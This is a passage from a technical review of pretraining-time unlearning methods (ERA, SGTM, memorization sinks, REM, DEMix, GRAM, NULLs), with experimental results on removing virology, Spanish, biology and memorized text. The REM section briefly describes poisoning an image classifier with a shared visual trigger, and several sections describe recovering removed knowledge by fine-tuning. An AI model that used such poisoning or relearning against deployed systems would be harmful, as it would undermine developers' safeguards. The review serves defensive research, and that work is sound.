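The researchers used two other methods for comparison. For data filtering, they trained a new model from random weights on only the retain stories. For RMU, which modifies an already trained model, they took a model trained on all the stories and adjusted the matrices through which its first six MLP layers write to the residual stream. They used a noise vector of length 100 for forget stories, weighted retain stories 200 times as heavily in the loss, and ran RMU for 500 steps. RMU scrambles what later layers receive on the forget topic but leaves most of the model's other weights unchanged, which may be why the knowledge returns so easily.

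All of this assumes that every forget story is labeled correctly. When labels were incomplete, ERA did better than filtering. The comparison measured how much each method raised the forget loss, both immediately and after retraining on 64 forget stories.

RMU did best before retraining, but retraining undid most of its effect. Filtering was the most robust to retraining. After retraining, ERA had a higher forget loss than RMU, but routing had made the model worse in general, so its forget loss was already higher before anything was deleted. For example, if a routed model goes from a loss of 1.7 to 1.8 after deletion and retraining, and another model goes from 1.5 to 1.6, the routed model ends with the higher loss, but both methods have removed the same amount. Judged by the increase in loss, ERA was about as robust as RMU. Applying RMU to a model already trained with ERA gave more resistance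 to retraining than either method alone.

This result is more modest than the one the researchers first announced. The original version of the paper called ERA nearly as resistant to retraining as a model that had never seen the forget stories. In a talk that October, Alex Turner, the co-author who supervised the work, described it as slightly worse than such a model and much better than RMU, noting that RMU is applied only after training. Those comparisons used the forget loss itself, which makes ERA look more resistant because it is a weaker model overall. The November figures are more reliable. Based on them, a developer with perfect labels has little reason to prefer ERA to filtering, except that a single training run produces versions with and without the forget knowledge.

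Sample stories from versions trained on four times as much data show the difference between a model that lacks knowledge and one that is damaged. Given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree", the filtered model treats the tree as a character and continues with "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The sentence is wrong about trees but otherwise fine. The ERA model continues with "So one day it got a yummy" and other broken phrases. It also makes errors on an unrelated prompt, though less often. Two samples per prompt are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the loss figures.

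### Twenty virology tokens in a larger model

The largest test used a 20-layer model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, and added roughly half of the forget set that accompanies WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, to make sure the model saw some virology. They chose 20 tokens as labels, including "COVID", "influenza", "pathogens", "herpes", "PCR" and "cell". When the model had to predict one of these tokens, gradients flowed to 80 chosen MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Gradients to the other neurons in those layers were multiplied by −5 × 10⁻⁸, which is effectively zero.

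After training they deleted the 640 neurons, repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two biology documents. In the November version of the paper, the losses were as follows:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 | +0.182 |
| The same, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 | +0.171 |
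| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 | +0.032 |

A rise of 0.182 means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 17%, compared with about 3% on general text. The second row is evidence that the effect is not just suppression of the 20 words.

However, the retraining used far more web text than biology text. The repair on web text ran for 32 steps of 128 passages, or more than 4 million tokens, while the attempt to restore performance on biology used the same two documents for 20 steps. More varied biology text might have closed much of the gap. After a reader of their announcement raised this objection, Cloud and colleagues instead retrained on fresh samples of the original training mixture, which includes some of the virology text. They did this twelve times, with different data each time. The web-text loss returned almost to its starting value,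 but the biology loss stayed about 0.1 above its own.

That still supports localization, though the effect is a little over half its original size. The table doesn't include a model of the same size trained without the virology text. Such a model might have had a biology loss far above 2.778, or only slightly above it because general web text teaches a good deal of biology. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether deletion removed most of the removable knowledge or a small part of it. The experiment shows that the method has some effect at 0.7 billion parameters, but a weak relearning test on two documents can't support a much stronger conclusion.

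### Settings that need careful tuning

Cloud and colleagues report that much of this depended on tuning. A developer has to decide which tokens to route, how many neurons to route them to, in which layers, how far to lower or reverse the weights on the other neurons, and how strongly to penalize activations. Small changes in these choices shifted the balance between removing the forget knowledge and keeping the rest. Even with tuned settings, the language models were noticeably worse on retain text. The researchers thought such tuning might be too expensive on larger models, where each trial means another pretraining run. They suspected a flaw in how they were applying the method rather than in the idea.

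Experiments would take much less compute if they started from a trained model. The researchers tried several ways of using ERA for fine-tuning, but none worked. One explanation they offer is that once a model has learned how to represent concepts, it is too late to rearrange those representations.

Cloud and colleagues stress a second limit, which is that their language-model experiments route token by token and ignore the surrounding words. "Cell" gets the same mask in a paper on viral infection, an article about prisons and a phone review. A passage that describes a dangerous procedure in ordinary words would contain none of the 20 labels and would train the whole network as usual. They found this crude approach surprisingly effective but expected some problems to need masks based on whole sequences. They considered it an open question how to choose data so that a broad capability ends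 up in one place. They also tried the method outside language, on an agent moving around a grid, and called that setting simplistic.

*Learn to be Unlearned*, a 2026 workshop paper, leaves part of that choice to an algorithm. It clusters the training data by meaning, without labels, and divides the model's parameters into separate blocks. A small router uses a text's cluster to select which blocks the text may update, while the forward pass still uses all of them. To remove a particular text later, the developer applies an existing unlearning method only to the block that holds it, instead of deleting the block. On two standard unlearning benchmarks, this preserved more of the model's general usefulness than existing methods did, with about the same amount of forgetting. These clusters may suit requests to delete someone's data better than they suit virology, because the dangerous part of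 a subject may not form its own cluster.

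## Selective gradient masking on parameters

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, runs the full backward pass and then discards the gradients of the weights that an example is not allowed to change. Cloud and colleagues had masked activations instead, which stops the gradient from passing further back through the network.

### Which weights are reserved

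The developer divides every transformer block in the same way. The forget parameters include each reserved MLP neuron's input weights, bias and output weights. They also include each reserved attention head's internal weights and its slice of the matrix that writes the heads' results back to the residual stream. The retain parameters are nearly everything else, including the embeddings and the biases added to the block's final outputs, which belong to no single neuron or head. All text can update the small normalization layers, which rescale the vectors.

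The largest model in the experiments has 254 million parameters in 16 blocks. SGTM reserves 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block, about 4.2 million weights in total, or 1.7% of the model. Because SGTM divides every block, forget text can't freely update any of them. Cloud and colleagues had masked only the earlier layers, so forget text could update all the later ones.

### Three kinds of training data

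On labeled forget text, the whole network is active in the forward pass, so the reserved parts can build on what the rest of the network already computes, such as grammar. After the backward pass, SGTM sets the gradients of all retain parameters to zero, so only the forget parameters change.

On labeled retain text, SGTM sets the reserved parts to zero in the forward pass, so they contribute nothing to the output and receive no gradient. Only the retain parameters change, and they learn to work without the reserved parts.

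SGTM applies no masking to unlabeled text, so this text can update every weight. In the main experiments, Shilov and colleagues labeled only 10% of the general text as retain text and left the other 90% unlabeled. A developer therefore needs to identify only a small amount of text that is certainly harmless. However, only the 10% labeled as retain text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved parts.

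A weight can keep changing after its gradient is set to zero, because AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, updates each weight using a running average of its past gradients. Roland and colleagues follow Shilov and colleagues in giving each set of parameters its own AdamW optimizer, which lets them skip the update for a protected set.

Masking parameters also makes labels coarser. An activation mask can differ between tokens, but a training step normally sums each weight's gradient over the whole batch, so the simplest approach is to give every text in a batch the same label. Shilov and colleagues label whole stories and encyclopedia articles.

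### What the change prevents

The network with two hidden neurons shows the difference. As before, the input is 2, the correct output is 3, and the developer has reserved the second neuron for forget data.

| Gradient for | Mask on activations | Mask on parameters |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, into the ordinary neuron | 0 | 0 |
| v₁, out of the ordinary neuron | −1 | 0 |
| w₂, into the reserved neuron | −1 | −1 |
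| v₂, out of the reserved neuron | −2 | −2 |
| The input, from any earlier layer | −0.5 | −1 |

The mask on activations left v₁ free to change, so after deletion the network produced 1.05 instead of its original 1. The mask on parameters protects v₁ too, so deletion returns the output to exactly 1. In a transformer, v₁ corresponds to the MLP's down-projection, the matrix that compresses the hidden layer back to the width of the residual stream. Activation masking lets every forget token update all of this matrix and all of the attention heads' output matrix.

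The last row of the table concerns the other gradients. Suppose a reserved neuron in an early layer affects the loss through both kinds of neuron in a later layer. Raising its activation would change the loss at a rate of −3 through the ordinary neurons and +1 through the reserved ones. The true gradient is −2, so training should raise the activation. An activation mask on the later layer blocks the −3 and leaves +1, so training lowers the activation instead. A parameter mask leaves the gradient at −2. Shilov and colleagues think the distortion from activation masks disrupts training, and it may partly explain why Cloud and colleagues' models performed worse in general.

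### Removing Spanish

For their first test, Shilov and colleagues used a Claude model to translate a collection of children's stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions. The English stories had 466 million tokens and the Spanish ones 718 million, because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Spanish into more pieces. Spanish made up about 61% of the tokens, although the parts reserved for it were only a small fraction of each block.

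When the labels caught every Spanish story, filtering removed Spanish as effectively as SGTM and generally left the model better at English. In that case, SGTM's only advantage is that one training run produces both versions of the model, as with ERA.

The training curves come from a run in which 1% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. After deletion, the SGTM model's loss on Spanish was almost the same as that of a model trained on no Spanish. Its English loss was about the same as that of a model trained on filtered data, which still contained the unlabeled 1%, after 80% of that model's training. At any given English loss, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than either this filtered model or a model trained with the method of Cloud and colleagues. Its advantage over filtering generally grows when more of the Spanish text is unlabeled.

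Spanish is probably an easy subject to separate, since nearly every word shows which language a text is in.

### Removing biology

Biology overlaps much more with neighboring subjects, so the Wikipedia experiment is a harder test. Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with whichever of 64 topics Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They measured general knowledge on articles about culture, geography, history and society, and related knowledge on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment.

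SGTM was compared with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on the three related topics, since articles about medicine, for example, contain a good deal of biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so more of their training text covered the remaining topics.

At any given loss on general or related knowledge, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model. At the end of training, its loss on related knowledge was between those of the weakly and strictly filtered models, so it kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strictly filtered model lacked. On general knowledge, it did slightly worse than the unfiltered model, equivalent to a 5% compute penalty, while both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one. The pattern was similar when the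 topic to remove was "Military and Warfare".

On biology, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 4–5% of the compute, and the SGTM model did as well as one trained with about 1%. The 1% figure is rough because it lies outside the range the researchers measured. The smallest model they used to convert losses into compute was trained with nearly 2% of the largest one's compute.

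Oddly, a model trained on biology articles with SGTM ends up with less biology knowledge than one trained without those articles. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to articles on other topics that mention biology. A filtered model learns biology from these, while in SGTM much of that knowledge goes into the reserved parts, which are later deleted. Deletion may also leave the remaining network predicting biology text less well than its knowledge allows. Calibration would not correct these errors if they depend on the context. Relearning tests help distinguish the two explanations.

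### Testing where the mask goes

Shilov and colleagues also ran four alternatives on the biology task, with the same number of reserved heads and neurons.

The activation masks of Cloud and colleagues balanced forgetting and retaining about as well as weak filtering did, but the model learned much more slowly. Its final losses were about the same as the weakly filtered model's losses 20% of the way through training. Another version, which switched off the ordinary heads and neurons in the forward pass on forget text, gave a similar balance. That model also learned more slowly than the weakly filtered one, but the gap was smaller.

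The other two were looser forms of SGTM. The first let forget text update the output matrices of the MLP and the attention heads. The second masked only the weights leading into the MLP neurons, leaving all the attention weights unmasked. Both had lower loss on general and related knowledge than full SGTM, but a worse trade-off between forgetting and retaining than full SGTM or either filter.

The version with open output matrices is the most informative, because it differs from full SGTM mainly in leaving open the route that activation masks also leave open. Opening that route was enough to lose the advantage over filtering. The result for Cloud and colleagues' method is harder to interpret because the method differs from SGTM in several ways. Cloud and colleagues had also found that it needed careful tuning, so a version tuned for this task might have done better than the 20% figure suggests.

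### Relearning biology

The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed before its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model, which was also the starting point for RMU.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The SGTM model needed about two-thirds that many tokens to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. Most of what RMU appeared to remove was probably still in the weights, though Shilov and colleagues tested only one set of RMU settings, which changed the MLP weights in 3 of the 16 blocks.

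However, the SGTM model was worse at general knowledge than both filtered models, which could by itself have slowed its relearning. The researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose general loss matched the SGTM model's, using checkpoints from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one.

The SGTM model now took about as many relearning steps as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss was higher than the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps. So its small lead over weak filtering in the table probably came from being a weaker model, but its general resistance to relearning did not. The researchers did not match the RMU model in this way, but a difference in general loss equivalent to about 5% of the compute is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

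In the repeated test, SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially, which supports the suspicion that part of the very high biology loss after deletion came from knowledge being suppressed rather than removed. The later part of the curve suggests that most of the knowledge was gone, or at least was as hard to recover as in a model trained on weakly filtered data.

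The comparison matched the models only on general knowledge. A model with less knowledge of medicine and chemistry probably needs more training before it can predict biology articles well, and the SGTM model had less knowledge of both than the finished weakly filtered model. Matching them on related knowledge too would make the test stricter.

### Giving memorized examples their own neurons

A model can also memorize texts word for word, usually because they appear many times in the training data, which is a problem for privacy and copyright. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan first tried a strict split in which repeated texts updated only reserved neurons and all other texts updated only the remaining neurons. The model generalized worse than an ordinary one because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts. Deleting the reserved neurons made it worse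 still, and the damage grew as training went on, because the other neurons had come to depend on them in the forward pass.

An alternative method lets every text update a shared group of neurons, which made up 70% of each MLP layer in the small experiments. The remaining 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons, and each text has an identifier that switches on a fixed 30% of that pool whenever the text appears. Patterns common to many texts are constantly reinforced in the shared neurons. The exact wording of one text is reinforced only when that text appears again, and updates from other texts partly erase it in between. The wording survives better in the text's sink neurons because they are active less often. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

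In the small experiment, the training data contained 100 stories repeated 128 times each among 20,000 others. An ordinary model memorized the repeated stories almost perfectly. Removing the sink neurons raised the loss on these stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on memorized stories and the loss on new ones, with little or no harm to general performance. The method still worked when 10% of the repeated stories' identifiers were wrong, but much less well at 50%. The researchers had not yet tested whether an attacker could still extract the texts.

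This approach probably suits single texts better than whole subjects. Every new biology article reinforces what the shared neurons have learned about biology, so they forget much less of it between articles. Shilov and colleagues' version with open attention weights closely resembles this method, and it was worse than filtering at removing biology knowledge.

### Redirecting corrupted data after training

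Image classifiers show the same limit. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested a related method that gives each image its own path through a group of neurons and removes those neurons after training. It worked on randomly mislabeled images, which have little in common, but failed on poisoned images, where an attacker had added the same visual trigger to each image and labeled them all as one class. It failed because the neurons shared by all images learned to associate the trigger with that class.

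Their own method, REM, starts from a classifier that has already trained on the bad data, when the developer has found only some of it. It has four steps:

1. Add new, randomly initialized neurons to the network.
2. Unlearn the known bad examples in the original part, without using any other data. This also damages the classifier's general accuracy.
3. Repair the accuracy by training on all the data, including the bad examples. Every known bad example uses the same path through the new neurons, while each other image gets a random one. Unlearning continues in the original part.
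4. Delete the new neurons.

The network can learn the corruption more easily in the shared path than in the original part. In one test, the developers knew of half the poisoned images. At the start, the network gave 99% of the poisoned images the attacker's label. After five rounds of training, the original part alone gave that label about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes.

Across three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, REM restored the correct label for 81% of the corrupted images. Retraining from scratch without the discovered corrupted examples restored only 54%, because the undiscovered ones were still in the data. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% with both methods. Redirection accounts for a fairly small part of the gain, since the same procedure without it restored 77%.

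Cloud and colleagues failed to make their method work on models that were already trained. Schoepf and colleagues suggest this may be because it is easier for further training to reuse neurons that already hold the information than to move it into new ones. REM therefore removes the information before trying to redirect it. Schoepf and colleagues tested REM only on image classifiers, and their scores measure label accuracy, not whether brief retraining on bad examples would bring the corruption back.

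## Switchable modules for separate kinds of knowledge

Selective gradient masking, as Shilov and colleagues tested it, puts everything the developer wants to remove into one reserved part of the network. But a biosecurity lab might need a model that knows virology and not hacking, while a network security firm might need the opposite. To serve both with one model, a developer needs a separate removable part for each subject.

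### One expert for each domain

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight MLPs of the same size, called experts. Each expert handled one domain of the training text, such as court opinions, medical papers, Amazon reviews or Reddit comments. A document passed only through the experts for its own domain, so the computation per token didn't grow. A model with 512 million parameters used only 125 million of them for each token. The attention layers and embeddings were trained on all eight domains.

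If a text has no label, DEMix weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. If a developer deletes an expert, DEMix weights the other seven in the same way on the texts that expert would have handled.

Deleting a domain's expert raised the model's perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, averaged over the eight domains. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A model retrained with other text in place of the domain had a perplexity of 30.6, so deletion had most of the effect of retraining. On web text and one of the two news collections, deletion raised perplexity more than retraining did. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most domain-specific learning probably happened in the experts, but warned that removing an expert doesn't guarantee forgetting,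 because the shared layers had also trained on the domain.

DEMix's developers gave every expert the same amount of training data and assumed that each domain had enough, but dangerous subjects are usually a tiny share of the data. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories, with four topics kept separate and 44 others pooled together. It had a compute ratio of only 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep. They blame the lack of a large shared MLP, which forces each expert to relearn basic language from its own small dataset. This explains the poor scores on single topics better than the similarly poor score on the pooled stories, whose expert had most of the data. The experiment's settings may also have contributed.

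### A shared core with small modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, keep the separate experts but make them small, and add a large MLP that is always on. With N datasets, one general and the others specialist, each MLP layer computes:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the vector entering the layer, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules, one for each specialist field. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. With four auxiliary modules and the switches set to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the layer's output is the core's contribution plus the first module's. Because an MLP adds up the contributions of its hidden neurons, each module is equivalent to a group of extra neurons in the same layer, much like the reserved neurons in selective gradient masking.

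An earlier abstract called the method a gradient-routed mixture of experts, but the method has no learned router. The dataset's label sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. The core consists of the core MLP, attention layers, embeddings and normalization layers.

Training uses two probabilities. Core robustness is the chance that a module is also active during a batch of general text. Auxiliary spread is the chance that a batch of specialist text also updates the core.

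| Batch | How often | Active in the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 1 − core robustness | Core | Core |
| General text | Core robustness | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology text | Auxiliary spread | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology text | 1 − auxiliary spread | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

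Auxiliary spread controls how much specialist knowledge leaks into the core. On the children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. The ratio on forgotten topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89 before relearning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after. At a spread of 1, an attacker could therefore recover nearly all the forgotten knowledge by brief fine-tuning. Selective gradient masking corresponds to a spread of 0, since labeled forget text never updates its retain parameters.

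Core robustness limits how much switching on a module disturbs the model's predictions about general text. At 0, the modules never process general text during training, and the compute ratio on general stories fell from 0.98 with every module off to 0.87 with one on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the two ratios were nearly equal, at about 0.93. At 1, the core never runs alone during training and comes to depend on the modules, so switching them all off lowered the ratio to 0.79.

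The third setting, the auxiliary factor, multiplies how often training draws on a specialist dataset. With a factor of 3, training uses virology batches about three times as often as it would if it sampled in proportion to each dataset's size, and uses fewer general batches to compensate.

### Switching story topics on and off

The first full test used a model with 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues took the first four topics in alphabetical order, including "Alien Encounters" and "A Deadline or Time Limit", and gave each its own module with about 6% of the model's parameters. Auxiliary spread was 0.3 and core robustness was 0.5.

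For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the 44 general topics alone and four that each added one specialist topic. They also tested branching, which trains a base model on general text only and then trains it on each specialist topic separately. One version adds a LoRA adapter for each topic, and the other fine-tunes a full copy of the model for each. They applied MaxEnt, the unlearning method that makes predictions uncertain, to a model trained on all the topics.

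The table gives compute ratios averaged over three runs. In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each forgotten topic.

| Method | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies of a filtered base | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
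| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are almost the same as filtering's in every column. The two branching methods seem to forget more, but they also did worse on general stories (0.84 and 0.87, compared with 0.94 for GRAM), so some of the difference is because they are weaker overall. After relearning, MaxEnt predicted the forgotten topics better than the ones it was supposed to retain.

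Because the stories overlap so much, even filtering leaves only a small gap between retained and forgotten topics (0.09 after relearning). The experiment is good evidence that GRAM imitates filtering, but it can't show how well either method would work on a subject with many facts of its own.

The researchers also raised the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, while keeping specialist text at 20% of training in total. Retained topics still scored about 0.9, and forgotten topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74. Forgotten topics tended to score higher when there were more topics. The researchers expected this because each module had less text to learn from.

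### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second test used real text and a model with 800 million parameters. The general data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Four specialist fields each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Three were the dual-use subjects of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private codebase.

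The researchers included ordinary arXiv papers in the general data and converted them to text in the same way as the specialist papers. Otherwise, a model could have scored well on nuclear physics partly because it had learned how papers are laid out.

Each field had a module of 49 million parameters. Auxiliary spread was 0.5, so half the specialist batches updated the core. Core robustness was 0.2, so each of the four modules was active on about 5% of general batches, or roughly 800 million tokens. With an auxiliary factor of 3, the virology module trained on about 120 million tokens of virology, counting repeats, and several times as much general text. It can still specialize, probably because the core already predicts most general text well, so the module has little to learn from that text. This explanation is inferred from the settings, and the researchers did not measure it.

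Averaged over five configurations (all modules off, or one on), GRAM scored close to the filtered models on both retained and forgotten fields. With the virology module on, it scored about 0.98 on virology. Forgotten knowledge was about as hard to recover by fine-tuning as in the filtered models. GRAM took one full training run, compared with five for filtering.

MaxEnt did much worse. Roland and colleagues tuned its learning rate and the weight on retained data separately for each configuration, and it achieved a low score on the forgotten fields, but fine-tuning then undid most of the change. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining individual neurons in publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning on cybersecurity text. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide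 hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

In this test, LoRA adapters on a filtered base model retained, forgot and resisted relearning about as well as GRAM, with the same training compute. The adapters had a rank of about 128, which is fairly large for LoRA, so that each had as many parameters as a GRAM module. They scored about 0.95 on virology. Fine-tuning used one general batch for every specialist batch.

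This matters because LoRA is the simpler method. Its base model never trains on labeled specialist text, so deleting the adapters leaves a model trained only on filtered data, whereas deleting GRAM's modules leaves a core that half of the specialist batches have updated. Roland and colleagues point out that their test suited LoRA, since the specialist data were small and the model saw the dataset only once. A field with billions of tokens might need more capacity than an adapter has. Until someone tests that, a developer who has accurate labels and needs only one field at a time has no clear reason to choose GRAM.

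In a smaller experiment with 100-million-parameter models, the researchers swapped the module types, training GRAM with LoRA adapters and attaching small MLPs to the filtered base. The scores depended more on the training procedure than on the shape of the module, which made little difference. GRAM is therefore distinctive in training the model on specialist and general text together from the start.

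### Turning on several modules at once

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Filtering would need a separate training run for each, and ten modules would require 1,024 runs. GRAM activates at most one module at a time during training, so it can replace all of these runs only if the modules also work in combinations it never trained on.

To test this, Roland and colleagues compared the model with only the virology module on and with all four modules on. GRAM's virology score stayed the same. When they added all four LoRA adapters together, scores fell in every category, including general text.

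Each LoRA adapter learns separately to correct the base model, so if two adapters learn the same general improvement for scientific papers, adding them together applies it twice. This could explain part of the LoRA result. GRAM's modules might avoid the problem because the core can learn what the fields have in common, and because general text trains the modules too. That is speculation, and GRAM's modules never train alongside each other either. The researchers say they don't have a clear account of why GRAM combines better.

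The evidence covers configurations with none, one or all four modules, and leaves out the six pairs and four triples. Those probably work as well, since they fall between configurations that do. But the four fields are an easy case because they are narrow and have little in common. Modules for related fields, such as virology and bacteriology, would be more likely to interfere with each other or to hold knowledge that the other needs.

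A developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number t between 0 and 1. As t increased, the score in the module's own field rose steadily from its ablated level to about 1, while the score on general text hardly moved. LoRA adapters behaved the same way. A developer could use this to give some users partial access, although halving the model's score on virology papers wouldn't necessarily halve the danger a user poses.

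Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to its production models. They also don't know what happens to the separation during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the method also works on larger models, the researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the general training data with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and kept the specialist text at 1% of that amount. At each size they compared GRAM, LoRA and one filtered model, always retaining virology and forgetting the other three fields.

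For all three methods, the compute ratio on forgotten fields fell as models grew, while the ratios on general text and virology stayed high. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on cybersecurity papers comes mostly from learning general English, which any training text provides, while a large model already knows English and makes more of its progress by learning facts about cybersecurity. Removing the field would therefore take away a bigger share of the large model's progress.

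Scores after relearning fell too, though the fixed size of the fine-tuning sample accounts for some of that.

The falling ratio is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the forgotten fields than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. The risk of misuse depends on absolute ability, and a model with 5 billion parameters and a ratio of 0.5 could be much better in those fields than a fully trained small model.

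The evidence is also weaker for the largest models. Results for models with up to 800 million parameters are averages of three runs, but each method was run only once at 2 billion and 5 billion. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score jumped above the trend. The researchers regard this value as an anomaly and drew a dotted line to show where they think it should be.

They trace it to a difference in how training batches were handled. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so it is processed in pieces, and the gradients are added up before the weights are updated once. In the GRAM and LoRA runs below 5 billion parameters, every piece of a batch had the same label and followed the same routing rule. In the 5-billion-parameter runs, a batch could mix general and specialist pieces, and the code froze the modules that weren't supposed to learn from each piece. The ordinary baseline used mixed batches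 at every size.

Unmixed batches weakened what GRAM's modules learned, so the researchers had raised the auxiliary factor to 3 or 4 to compensate. They left it there for the 5-billion run, where it was no longer needed. To check the explanation, they trained models with 200 million parameters both ways, with the auxiliary factor at 1:

| Method | Batches | Retained field | Forgotten fields |
|---|---|---|---|
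| GRAM | Unmixed | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| LoRA | Unmixed | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| LoRA | Mixed | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Mixing the batches changed GRAM's retained score a lot but its forgotten scores very little, which fits the explanation. However, each figure comes from a single run, and nobody reran the 5-billion model with a lower factor. The effect may also be less specific to GRAM than the researchers conclude, because an ordinary model scored only 0.76 on the specialist fields when trained on unmixed batches, compared with 1 when trained on mixed ones.

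The researchers raised the auxiliary factor to bring GRAM's retained score closer to that of filtering, so the close match on virology in the smaller models is partly a result of tuning. The match on forgotten fields is more convincing.

### Removing what one document taught

GRAM needs a module for each field, which is practical for four or twenty fields but not for millions of documents. A publisher might ask a developer to remove one article, and the developer can't know in advance which one. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted their earlier memorization sinks to this problem and called the resulting models NULLs.

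Memorization sinks had a shared group of neurons and a pool that the developer deleted as a whole. With NULLs, the developer can instead remove each source of text separately. A source can be a document, a publisher or a cluster of related texts. In the main experiment, each source was a Wikipedia article, and each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. The article's title seeded a random number generator that picked 100 of the 8,000. Those 100 and the shared neurons were active whenever the model trained on the article.

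Each sink neuron is assigned to roughly 75,000 of the approximately 6 million articles, but two articles have on average only 1.25 of their 100 sink neurons in common, so each article's combination is effectively unique. As with memorization sinks, the network stores a fact found in only one article mainly in the sink neurons, and a fact repeated in many articles in the shared neurons.

To unlearn an article, the developer stops using its combination of neurons. In the tests, Ghosal and colleagues switched on the neurons for the most similar other article instead. They measured knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions, dividing the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. They counted a fact as known if this ratio was above 1.

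For most facts found only in the removed article, the ratio fell to near zero. Facts that also appeared elsewhere were largely unaffected. Some facts found only in that article survived, but a model retrained without it could also predict them, presumably by inferring them from related knowledge. On average, the results were close to those of retraining for every kind of fact. Two standard unlearning methods damaged knowledge of facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target.

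Roland and colleagues describe this concurrent work as isolating individual facts, but more exactly, it removes whatever was unique to one source. A developer can't use it to delete a single sentence, and if ten articles repeat a fact, removing any one of them won't remove the fact.

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and the books, treating all seven as one source. With the books' neurons turned off, the model did about as well on the books as one that had never seen them. It also matched that model when they searched for prompts that would extract the text, and when they fine-tuned it on part of the books. By contrast, ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method.

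These tests switched the neurons off but left their weights in place. That is enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers. If the weights were public, someone who knew an article's title could presumably regenerate its combination of neurons and switch them back on. Deleting the neurons permanently would prevent that, but each deletion would also remove a few neurons that other articles use. By simple arithmetic, deleting the neurons of about 55 unrelated articles would remove half the pool.

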